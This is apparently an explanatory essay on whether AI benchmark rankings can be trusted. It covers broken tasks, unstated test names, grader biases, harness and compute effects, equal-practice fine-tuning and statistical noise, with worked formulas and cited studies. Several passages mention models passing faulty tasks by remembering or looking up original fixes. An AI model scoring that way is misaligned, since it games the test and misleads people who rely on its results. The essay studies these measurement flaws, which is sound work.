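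One likely reason is that developers can train coding models on test results but have no equally easy way to tell whether a research idea is worth pursuing. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are also the easiest to train on, so a coding score may be a poor guide to work that depends on judgement.

### AI fiction beside professional fiction

Fiction requires judgement from the first sentence, but EQ-Bench's ratings can't show how a model would compare with a professional writer, because there are none in its pool.

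In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Another 131 ordinary readers and 28 experts then chose between pairs of texts without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, the experts preferred the human text 82.7% of the time.

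The experts' preference reversed after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, in this case an author's complete works. They then preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The ordinary readers preferred the AI writing both before and after fine-tuning.

In Elo terms, losing 82.7% of comparisons puts the AI about 272 points behind the human writers, and winning 62% puts it about 85 points ahead. That shift of 357 points is close to the 361-point gap between the best and worst models on Hemingway-bench. The two scales come from different texts and readers, so the match is a coincidence, but it suggests that how someone prepares a model can matter as much to expert readers as which model they choose. A leaderboard that tests each model as released, from a short prompt, can't measure this effect.

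A benchmark could use the same judging question as this experiment, so the difference between them lies elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), reprints the question that its study put to readers. They saw two excerpts, with no indication of the source, and chose the better one for writing quality, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness. A model grader could easily receive the same instructions.

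The experiment's task was quite different from a benchmark's, though. A benchmark prompt such as the comic scene narrated by a parked car requires the model to find a voice, invent a situation and bring it to an end. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's models had a voice to copy and were fine-tuned on everything the author had published in it. Good imitation is a skill that ghostwriters are paid for, but it doesn't show that the same model could invent a voice. The human writers were imitating too, so the experiment did not test the fiction they would choose to write.

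A preference for an excerpt also doesn't show whether a publisher could use the book. An editor needs a plot that holds together over hundreds of pages and a writer who can revise one chapter in response to criticism without spoiling a later one. Neither the blind comparisons nor the benchmarks require a second draft. A model might do badly at these tasks, as it might with code that someone has to maintain for years. Or it might improve a great deal with an editor's notes, as Claude's Rust code did with feedback from its reviewers.

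## Why can a ranking hold when the scores are wrong?

A benchmark can rank two models correctly even when its scores are badly wrong about how much work each can do. The ranking depends only on the difference between the scores, and an error that adds or removes the same number of points for both models doesn't change that difference.

### What broken tasks do to a score

Suppose that a share b of a benchmark's tasks are broken. A model passes a share p of the sound tasks and a share g of the broken ones, perhaps by guessing a required name or remembering a fix. Its score is

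score = (1 − b) × p + b × g

OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, so let b be 30%. Model A passes 80% of the sound tasks, model B passes 70%, and both pass 10% of the broken ones:

A: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%

B: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10% = 52%

Both scores are about 20 points too low, but A still comes first. Subtracting one score from the other shows why:

score_A − score_B = (1 − b) × (p_A − p_B)

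Since g is the same for both models, it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the order stays the same. We don't need to know g, or even which tasks are broken. If the broken tasks had very lenient tests and both models passed 95% of them, the scores would be 84.5% and 77.5%. Both would be too high instead of too low, but the gap would still be 7 points.

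In principle the order holds at any share of broken tasks below 100%, but broken tasks shrink the gap between models, and a smaller gap is harder to tell from luck. In a benchmark of 731 tasks with 30% broken, A leads B by 51 passes on the roughly 512 sound tasks. The 219 broken tasks add 22 passes to each model's total, give or take a few. If the results are independent, A's lead is about 3.4 times its standard error, compared with 4.4 times if all 731 tasks were sound. The faulty benchmark separates these two models about as well as a sound benchmark with 420 tasks.

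That loss matters most when models are close together. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top two entries on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more are within 14 tasks of them.

Assuming an equal g is most realistic for tasks that nobody can pass, such as those that need a software package that is no longer available. It is less realistic when a test requires an unstated name, since one model may guess or remember it and another may not. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for tests in SWE-bench Verified that require such details. On average, 31% of the 30 best submissions solved a task with this fault, compared with 88% for the other tasks. These averages show how far g can fall below p, but not whether g is similar for all 30 submissions. A more direct check is to repair or remove the faulty tasks and rank the models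 again.

### Repairing the tasks

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older version of the command-line benchmark that now appears in launch announcements. In 16 of them, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one test required the model to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte. This rule was missing from the instructions, so the repair added it. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release.

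When 19 agents, each a model in a particular harness, ran on both versions, their scores differed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.958.

If all 28 tasks had been completely broken, with the same g for every agent, repairing them would have widened the gaps between agents by about 46%, since 1/(1 − 28/89) is 1.46. The gaps actually widened by about 4%, so most of the 28 tasks must have been only slightly faulty. Five of them account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates. At most 15% of attempts at each of these five passed before the repairs, and more than half passed afterwards. If we count only those five as broken, the formula predicts that the gaps would widen by 6%, which is much closer to 4%.

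The repairs didn't help every agent equally. Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's own harness, gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted and climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and making a hard task solvable doesn't help an agent that couldn't have solved it anyway. Some repairs also made the tests stricter. The broad order was sound before the repairs, but a customer choosing between two agents ranked next to each other could have chosen differently afterwards.

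### Removing the tests that need unstated names

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) is a benchmark of longer programming projects. It divides part of a real project's history into milestones, each a group of related code changes, and an agent works through them in sequence. *MemTrace* (2026) lists 98 graded milestones in the benchmark from seven projects, including 23 from go-zero (a framework for web services) and 12 from scikit-learn.

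Tests for such milestones are especially likely to rely on names that aren't stated. A bug fix mostly changes functions that already exist, so a model can look up their names. When a milestone adds a feature, the names it needs may not appear anywhere in the code yet. According to *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), benchmark designers who withhold these names make part of the test guesswork, but detailed hints may reveal how to write the solution.

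A study from October 2026 examined 35 published runs on SWE-Milestone and found that 25 of the 98 milestones depended on names or file paths that the instructions didn't state. Agents failed 80.6% of the affected units of work, compared with 48.4% of comparable units without the fault. In the terms of the formula, g is 19.4% and p is 51.6%. If those rates held for whole milestones, with b at 25/98, the average score would be

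0.745 × 51.6% + 0.255 × 19.4% = 43.4%

which is about 8 points lower than it should be. The real loss might be smaller, because milestones that introduce many new names may also be harder in ways that the comparison missed. It could also be larger, because the milestones build on each other. If an agent gives a function a different name at one stage, tests at a later stage may fail for the same reason.

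The ranking held when the study removed the affected tests, even though the errors hadn't affected all agents quite equally. Agents that reproduced the names from the original project gained from those tests. Their advantage was evidently too small to overturn the ranking of these 35 runs, but it could affect which of two closely matched agents ranks higher.

*ALIAS* (2026) shows how a grading flaw can lower one model's score more than another's. Models in this benchmark write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave so that a program can check the design. In 78 of its 111 tasks, the description leaves out a name that the usual grading method requires. When new names replaced the original ones, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 10.4 points and GPT-5's by 2.4. With a grader that ignored names and checked behaviour, Opus 4.8's score fell by 3.1 points and GPT-5's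 didn't fall. Requiring exact names therefore accounted for 7.3 points of Opus 4.8's loss and all 2.4 points of GPT-5's.

### The ImageNet experiment

The best-known evidence that rankings can hold when scores are wrong comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They had reason to fear that the newest classifiers were good at those particular images but not much better than older ones at recognising anything else.

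In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test for image classifiers. They took 10,000 images from Flickr, the photo site that supplied the original test's images, and had crowd workers check the labels in much the same way as before. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test than on the original. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

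The order barely changed. The classifier in 21st place stayed 21st, and AlexNet, a famous early one, stayed 64th. There was some movement at the top, where the first-placed classifier fell to third and the fourth-placed one rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated those two on the old test. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Classifiers that scored 80% and 70% on the old images would score about 69% and 57.5% on the new ones, so the gap between them would grow slightly, from 10 points to about 11. If the latest gains had come from years of tuning to the old images, they should have shrunk on the new ones.

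Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They also built versions of the test from images that more of the crowd workers had recognised. All the versions had correct labels and came from the same source, but average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. Seemingly minor choices about which photographs to include changed accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst classifiers they tested that came after AlexNet.

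To illustrate how the order could survive, they described a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and each image has a difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, a classifier's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy, but the one with more skill stays ahead. A difficult image is therefore unlike a broken task. It lowers scores without diluting them, because the more skilled classifier is still more likely to get it right.

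Recht and colleagues did not claim that this explanation was correct, and it assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. If one classifier were better at animals and another at vehicles, a new test with more vehicles could reverse their order.

The result may not carry over to language models for other reasons too. The ImageNet classifiers had mostly learned from the same training images by similar methods, and Recht and colleagues suggest that this similarity may have limited overfitting. Developers of language models use different and largely secret training data, so one model may have seen far more of a benchmark's answers than another. Some language models can also search the web for answers during a test, which the image classifiers couldn't do. And the experiment changed only the images, so it can't show whether a ranking holds when the tests are faulty or the grader is biased.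 Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that the result shows a ranking can hold, but doesn't prove that benchmark rankings hold in general.

Some evidence suggests that coding ability also behaves partly like a single scale. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) marked patches against a list of requirements without running them. It ranked 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified using only patches that had failed the tests, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.968 with the usual one. Systems that solve more tasks apparently also come closer to solving the ones they fail. However, the study covers only one benchmark, and its marks may partly reflect the grader's memory of the original fixes.

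### Ranking answers without an answer key

A grader's errors can cancel out, much as errors from broken tests do. If the grader agrees with readers more than half the time, and equally often whichever model they prefer, its mistakes shrink a lead without reversing it. Researchers need a task where they already know the right order to check whether real graders' mistakes are balanced enough for this to work.

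In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks of questions with known answers: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), Big-Bench Hard, or BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), and SimpleQA (obscure facts). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. A grader that wasn't shown the correct answer then compared two models' answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident in. They used a Bradley-Terry calculation to turn these choices into a ranking of 10 to 27 models, and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

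The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings for four of the graders.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | o3 | phi-4 | gemma-3-27b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, Spearman's correlation was above 0.9 on the first four benchmarks, and only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models were in the wrong order. SimpleQA is an exception, although the paper's summary gives 0.9 for all five benchmarks.

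SimpleQA is also the best test of a weak grader, because gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of its questions. By comparing answers, gpt-oss-20b still put about 80% of the pairs of models in the right order. When it marked each answer as correct or incorrect instead, it put 38% of the pairs in the wrong order. But comparing answers doesn't reliably help a weak grader. The pairwise ranking from phi-4 was little better than random, and gemma-3-27b did much better by marking answers one at a time (a tau of 0.67).

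In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. A ranking based only on these pairs still had a tau of 0.68 with the ranking by accuracy.

Part of the reason was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model answers the question and then goes on to repeat phrases or invent more questions. The smallest Qwen model did this in 97.8% of its answers to BBH, and GPT-4o never did. Graders were less likely to choose answers with echo, and the models that echoed also tended to be less accurate. To test whether echo itself influenced the verdicts, Remeli and Hardt added it to some answers. When they added it to the first answer, o3 chose that answer 29% of the time, down from 65%. When exactly one of the answers was correct, adding echo had no clear effect.

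Correcting the ratings for other superficial preferences, such as length, formatting and favouritism towards models from the grader's own company, changed the rankings only slightly. Remeli and Hardt had made the task easier by removing models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but this seems to have mattered little. On GSM8K, keeping those models increased the total from 27 to 41 and lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

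### Why this doesn't settle the case for prose

Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to questions with known answers and don't settle whether it applies to open-ended tasks. A comic scene narrated by a parked car, for example, can't be correct or incorrect, so a grader's ranking of models on comic writing can't be compared with a ranking by accuracy.

Their results on echo also give a reason for doubt. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the grader could judge by correctness, and a superficial fault hardly affected its choice. Two competent stories are more like the pairs where both answers were right, so the grader has to rely on other features. Echo happened to be a useful feature for ranking models because weaker models had more of it. Nobody has shown that the features graders reward in fiction, such as dense metaphors, are more common in better writers. If they aren't,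 the same mechanism that kept the accuracy rankings in order could produce a wrong ranking of stories.

People can agree in advance on the right answers to a mathematics benchmark, but a writing benchmark has no such answers to measure accuracy against. The nearest substitute is a ranking by human readers, and even a perfect match with it would only show that a grader's ranking reflects those readers' taste.

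### Why Lech Mazur's benchmark gave up average marks

Lech Mazur's fiction benchmark switched from average marks to pairwise comparisons in April 2026. The reason is easier to see if we split a mark into three parts:

mark = quality of the story + generosity of the grader + ease of the prompt

This is a simplification, but it shows how an average can mislead. If one model happens to get easier prompts or more generous graders, its average rises even though its writing is no better. In the new version, two models write stories from the same list of ten required elements, including a character, an object, a setting and a tone. One grader then compares the two stories. The grader's generosity and the ease of the prompt are the same for both, so they cancel, like g in the formula for coding scores. Mazur's stated aim is to judge which story better meets the same brief.

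Comparisons also help when marks bunch together. The two models that Motwani and colleagues trained were almost level on the old scale, but direct comparisons on another fiction test separated them clearly. A grader that would give two stories the same mark can still prefer one, and in Mazur's version it also gives the margin. A program corrects for any tendency to favour the story shown first, then combines the margins into a rating. In the first published ranking of 23 models, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting came first, with an estimated 92% chance of beating another model from the pool, compared with 2% for the last model.

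The change doesn't remove a grader's preference for one model's style, because that part of the error differs between the two stories and doesn't cancel. The choice of rating formula can matter too. Mazur uses a method based on psychologist Louis Thurstone's work and also publishes Bradley-Terry ratings for reference. Thurstone's method ranked ERNIE 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast 17th and 18th, while the Bradley-Terry ratings put them last, both at an extreme −14.98. They had probably lost every comparison the calculation counted. In that case, no finite Bradley-Terry rating fits the results, and the calculated value keeps falling until the program stops.

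## When does the ranking mislead too?

A benchmark with faulty tasks still ranks models correctly as long as the faults affect every model's score about equally. If one model scores much higher than another on the faulty tasks, their order can reverse.

### Faults that help one model more

Suppose again that 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken. Model A passes 80% of the sound tasks but only 5% of the broken ones. Model B passes 70% of the sound tasks and 40% of the broken ones, perhaps because it has memorized more of the original fixes.

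A: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 5% = 57.5%

B: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%

B comes first, although A solves more of the tasks that say anything about skill. With g no longer the same for both models, the difference between the scores has a second part:

score_A − score_B = (1 − b) × (p_A − p_B) + b × (g_A − g_B)

When b is 30%, B has to do more than 23 points better on the broken tasks to overturn A's 10-point lead on the sound ones. To overturn a 2-point lead, B has to do just under 5 points better. On SWE-Bench Pro, that would be about 11 of the roughly 219 broken tasks.

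Answer retrieval can produce differences of that size, since some models look up fixes far more often than others. A test can also favour a model whose usual choices happen to match its unstated requirements. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task about QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. The model has to set up QEMU so that other software can send it key presses. The test looks for the control channel at /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, a location that the instructions don't mention, so a model that puts a working channel somewhere else fails.

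There is direct evidence that the tests wrongly pass patches more often for some entries than for others. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, analysed the top 30 entries on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. An earlier study, SWE-ABS, had rechecked these entries' passing patches with stricter tests. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median entry's passing patches, and the rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across entries. Chance explains some of that range, but the differences beyond chance were typically about 2 percentage points, while neighbouring entries' leaderboard scores were usually only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

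Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. When Dong and colleagues instead removed the same share of passes at random, about 8 pairs also reversed, so the reversals don't show that lenient tests had distorted the order. The neighbours' scores were so close that any change of this size would have reversed about as many pairs. The correction mattered more for larger differences. Before it, 23 of the 30 entries were statistically level with the leader, but afterwards the leading group had only five.

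### Reordering after faulty tasks are removed

Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 audit 168 benchmarks for faults in each task's instructions, software environment and grading. For SWE-bench Verified, Claude also read records of models' attempts. Human reviewers checked a sample of 25 serious faults it reported in that benchmark and fully confirmed 23.

Removing every task with a reported fault, serious or minor, left the top three entries in place. Below them, an entry using Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 15th to 7th, and one using Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 5th to 13th. With those tasks removed, the two entries' scores differed by half a point.

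The new ranking also depended on which faults were grounds for removing a task. The coding agent Warp was 11th on the original leaderboard. It rose to 4th when Wang and colleagues removed all the flagged tasks, but fell to 15th when they removed only those with serious faults. Neither position is obviously correct. The Terminal-Bench 2 ranking changed more than the SWE-bench Verified ranking under both rules, though GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness stayed first.

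These changes in rank look much larger than those Buchanan and colleagues found when they repaired Terminal-Bench, where no agent moved more than three places. One reason is that their 19 agents varied widely in ability, with the weakest scoring below 40%, whereas Wang and colleagues show the top of each leaderboard, where scores are close together. Removing tasks also makes the order less stable, even if those tasks were sound, because fewer remain to compare models on.

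### Practising for the test

A ranking can mislead even if every task is sound and no model has seen the answers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what happens when some models have had more practice than others at the kind of task in a benchmark. They call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require training on the benchmark's own questions.

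One study compared 56 base models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further as assistants. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power.

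Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

Equal scores after heavy training don't prove that practice caused the original gap, because the training could have hidden some other advantage of the newer models. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only some copies of the older models. This produced a gap between the copies much like the one between older and newer models. Giving all the copies the same further practice removed the gap.

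They also changed the format of the questions. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) are usually scored by checking which answer has the highest probability under the model as a continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options. Newer models had no advantage under that method, but they scored higher than older ones when the questions listed options from A to D, as MMLU's do. On MMLU, removing the list of options eliminated their lead. Much of their apparent advantage in knowledge was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

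Giving models equal practice moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking. The largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively. In the ImageNet experiment, by contrast, classifiers kept almost the same order on new photographs. Koyejo points out that the ImageNet result covers a fresh, harder test of the same kind and doesn't extend to models that have trained for the test to different degrees.

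The same thing could easily happen in coding. A developer might train a model on thousands of GitHub bug reports, rewarding patches that pass the projects' tests, without using any SWE-bench tasks. The model would get better at fixing bugs of that kind, which is useful to customers who have them, but it might not get any better at designing a new program. Replacing the benchmark's tasks with new ones wouldn't remove the model's advantage, because it has practised the format and not the particular tasks.

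### Ranking models after equal practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy more widely, to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They first ranked the models as released. Then they fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They chose the best version of each using separate validation questions and tested it on the benchmark's usual test questions.

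As released, the models ranked quite differently on different benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that they put 24% of the pairs of models in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, the average tau rose to 0.76, which reduced that share to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau was only 0.55 before fine-tuning, and it rose to 0.84 afterward.

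Part of the agreement probably comes from the wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Once all the models have had the same practice, one that is 200 times larger will rank first on most benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explained 86% of the variation in the fine-tuned scores, up from 70%, and that it closely followed the computing power used to train each model. The 24 benchmarks also include no coding or creative writing, so the result may not apply to either.

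Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, which is the right thing to compare if a company plans to fine-tune the model it chooses. A programmer who will use a model as sold needs to know how well it works now, including any benefit from its developer's training. Rankings by potential and by current performance can differ, as they did when fine-tuning reversed expert readers' preference between human and AI imitations of famous authors.

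Users generally can't apply this method to closed models, because they don't have the model files. Even if developers offer fine-tuning as a service, customers can't check that rival services train their models in the same way. The method also needs many suitable examples. Multiple-choice questions are plentiful, but good examples of repairs to large programs, or of stories that experts admire, are much scarcer.

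### How large a lead needs to be

Chance alone can put the weaker of two models first. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If two models both score around 80% and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points. A 2-point lead is smaller than that standard error, and two equally good models would be at least 2 points apart about 43% of the time.

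Models that take the same tasks can be compared more precisely, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Only tasks that one model passes and the other fails affect the gap. If the models disagree on a share d of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√((d − gap²) / n)

If two models disagree on 10% of 500 tasks and their scores differ by 2 points, the standard error of that gap is about 1.4 points. The lead is then about 1.4 standard errors, which is still weak evidence. Of the 50 tasks they disagree on, the leader passes 30 and the other model passes 20. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

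The table shows roughly how large a lead must be for chance to produce it less than 5% of the time, if both models score near 80% and attempt each task once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lead needed, independent results | Lead needed, same tasks with 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 11.8 points | 6.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | 731 | 4.1 points | 2.3 points |

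Adding tasks helps the ranking only if some models might pass them and others fail. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains that tasks contribute most to the order when about half the agents pass them, and little when nearly all pass or nearly all fail.

Assuming disagreement on 10% of tasks may also be optimistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

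Variation of that size implies that two runs of the same model would produce different results on more than a fifth of the tasks. If two models were each run once, this variation alone would give the difference between their scores a standard error of about 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Averaging five runs would cut the variation by more than half, but the scores would still depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

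### When the leaders are level

As models improve, the top scores tend to bunch together, and the gaps between them become too small to measure reliably. In September 2024, the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard spanned 19.2 points. Dong and colleagues could divide them into three tiers, or groups whose members are too close for the benchmark to rank. By September 2026, the top ten spanned only 3.6 points and formed a single tier, with no significant difference within any of the 45 possible pairs.

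The best of these entries solved about 80% of the tasks, so the benchmark no longer clearly distinguished them, even though they were still short of the top score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this stagnation, and reserves the word saturation for cases where the leaders are also close to the highest possible score. Better models may again get clearly different scores on a stagnant benchmark, but a saturated one leaves little room for that.

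Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get a ratio R, then calculated

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

The number of benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues count as saturated depends heavily on how they estimated the error in the scores. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of n tasks as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 78% on 500 tasks. Their method gives an index of 0.97, which is very high saturation, while using all 500 tasks gives 0.55, which is moderate. When they made the same change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category,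 though the order from most to least saturated remained much the same. The index also treats the best score so far as the highest possible, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks tended to be more saturated. The link with size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Akhtar and colleagues also report that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to show that keeping a benchmark private makes no difference.

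Broken tasks affect the ranking especially when scores are high. When two models both pass every sound task, p_A − p_B is zero, and the gap between their scores is just b × (g_A − g_B). The benchmark then ranks the models entirely by how they do on its broken tasks. A model can reach 96% or 97% on SWE-bench Verified only by passing most of the tasks that OpenAI judged broken, so the order of two models with those scores could depend mostly on remembered fixes and lucky guesses.

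A tie can also mislead, because a pass doesn't show how good a solution is. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks that measure a quantity such as speed but report only whether it meets a threshold. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same number of passes. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, all their attempts passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Each model had only three attempts per task, so this doesn't establish that Opus 5 is better overall. But giving credit for speed could separate models that tie on passes, without any new tasks.

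### The same model in another harness

The harness can change a score by far more than the gap between competing entries. When Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, it scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the simpler Terminus-2 harness. The ten best entries on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard that Wang and colleagues audited were all within 7.4 points of each other.

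Most of the difference came from speed. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the normal time limit, most of GPT-5.4's 20-point gap disappeared, and GPT-5.4 mini's gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Under the normal limit, more than half of failed attempts in their tests ran out of time. A customer who can leave a model working overnight might therefore prefer a different model or harness than a customer who needs an answer within minutes.

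Scores also depend on the computer running the test. According to *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic found a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between its largest and smallest allocations of computing resources. Companies also sometimes run different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A model that scored 80% on 477 tasks could score from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500.

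If a change of harness raised every model's score equally, the order would survive. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how far this holds, using nearly 30,000 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks. They estimated the reliability of a ranking of models as

reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(n × h))

M is the variation in the models' general ability, which the ranking is supposed to reflect. T is the variation that arises because some models are better suited to particular tasks, and H is the equivalent variation for harnesses. E is all other variation, n is the number of tasks, and h is the number of harnesses. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only general ability.

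Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n × h) but not H/h. If H is as large as M and the test uses two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to the nine benchmarks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

Rankings of combinations of model and harness were very reliable (0.935 to 0.994), but rankings of the models themselves were much less so (0.148 to 0.841). So even when a leaderboard reliably shows which complete product did best on its tasks, it may be a poor guide to which model would do best in another product.

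The figures for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses, and on some benchmarks hardly any models ran in more than one. For example, 24 models were tested on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, but only two of them ran in both harnesses. This gives very little evidence about whether changing the harness would reorder the other 22. In the Center for AI Safety's test on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and nano did swap places when the harness changed, though the gaps were small.

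Testing every model in one standard harness doesn't fully solve the problem, because the harness may suit some models better than others. Testing each model in its developer's own harness compares the products fairly, but doesn't show how much of a lead comes from the model rather than the harness. Running every model in several harnesses would show this, but would cost several times as much.

### Checking whether a lead is real

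Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark, with the same tasks, time limit and number of attempts. Dong and colleagues looked at 57 documents in which seven AI companies reported results for their flagship models. Only about a third of the results on tool-use tasks were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship.

If the results for each task are public, a reader can check whether A's lead over B is luck by counting the tasks that only A passed and the tasks that only B passed. The lead is probably more than luck if the difference between the two counts is greater than twice the square root of their sum. With 30 tasks against 20, the difference is 10 and the threshold is about 14, so A and B should count as tied. With 35 against 15, the threshold is the same but the difference is 20, so A's lead is probably more than luck. Without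 results for each task, the larger margins in the table above are safer.

This test is for two models chosen in advance. Someone who searches a top ten for significant gaps makes 45 comparisons, and about two of them would look significant by chance even if all ten models were equally good. The model in first place has probably also had some luck, for the same reason that a developer gains by publishing the best of several private results on Arena. Running the benchmark again on the top few models gives a fairer comparison than the original run.

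A reader can also recalculate the scores without the tasks that auditors have called faulty. If the lead disappears, removing the same number of tasks at random, several times, gives a useful comparison. A lead that also disappears in many of the random trials was too small to trust. If the lead remains in those trials and disappears only when the faulty tasks are removed, the faults are the more likely explanation.

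A lead that appears on several different benchmarks is less likely to come from practice at one format. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each benchmark partly on how well its ranking agrees with those of similar benchmarks. But agreement is reassuring only if the benchmarks don't share a weakness. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both use old fixes from public projects, so a model that remembers such fixes may lead on both.

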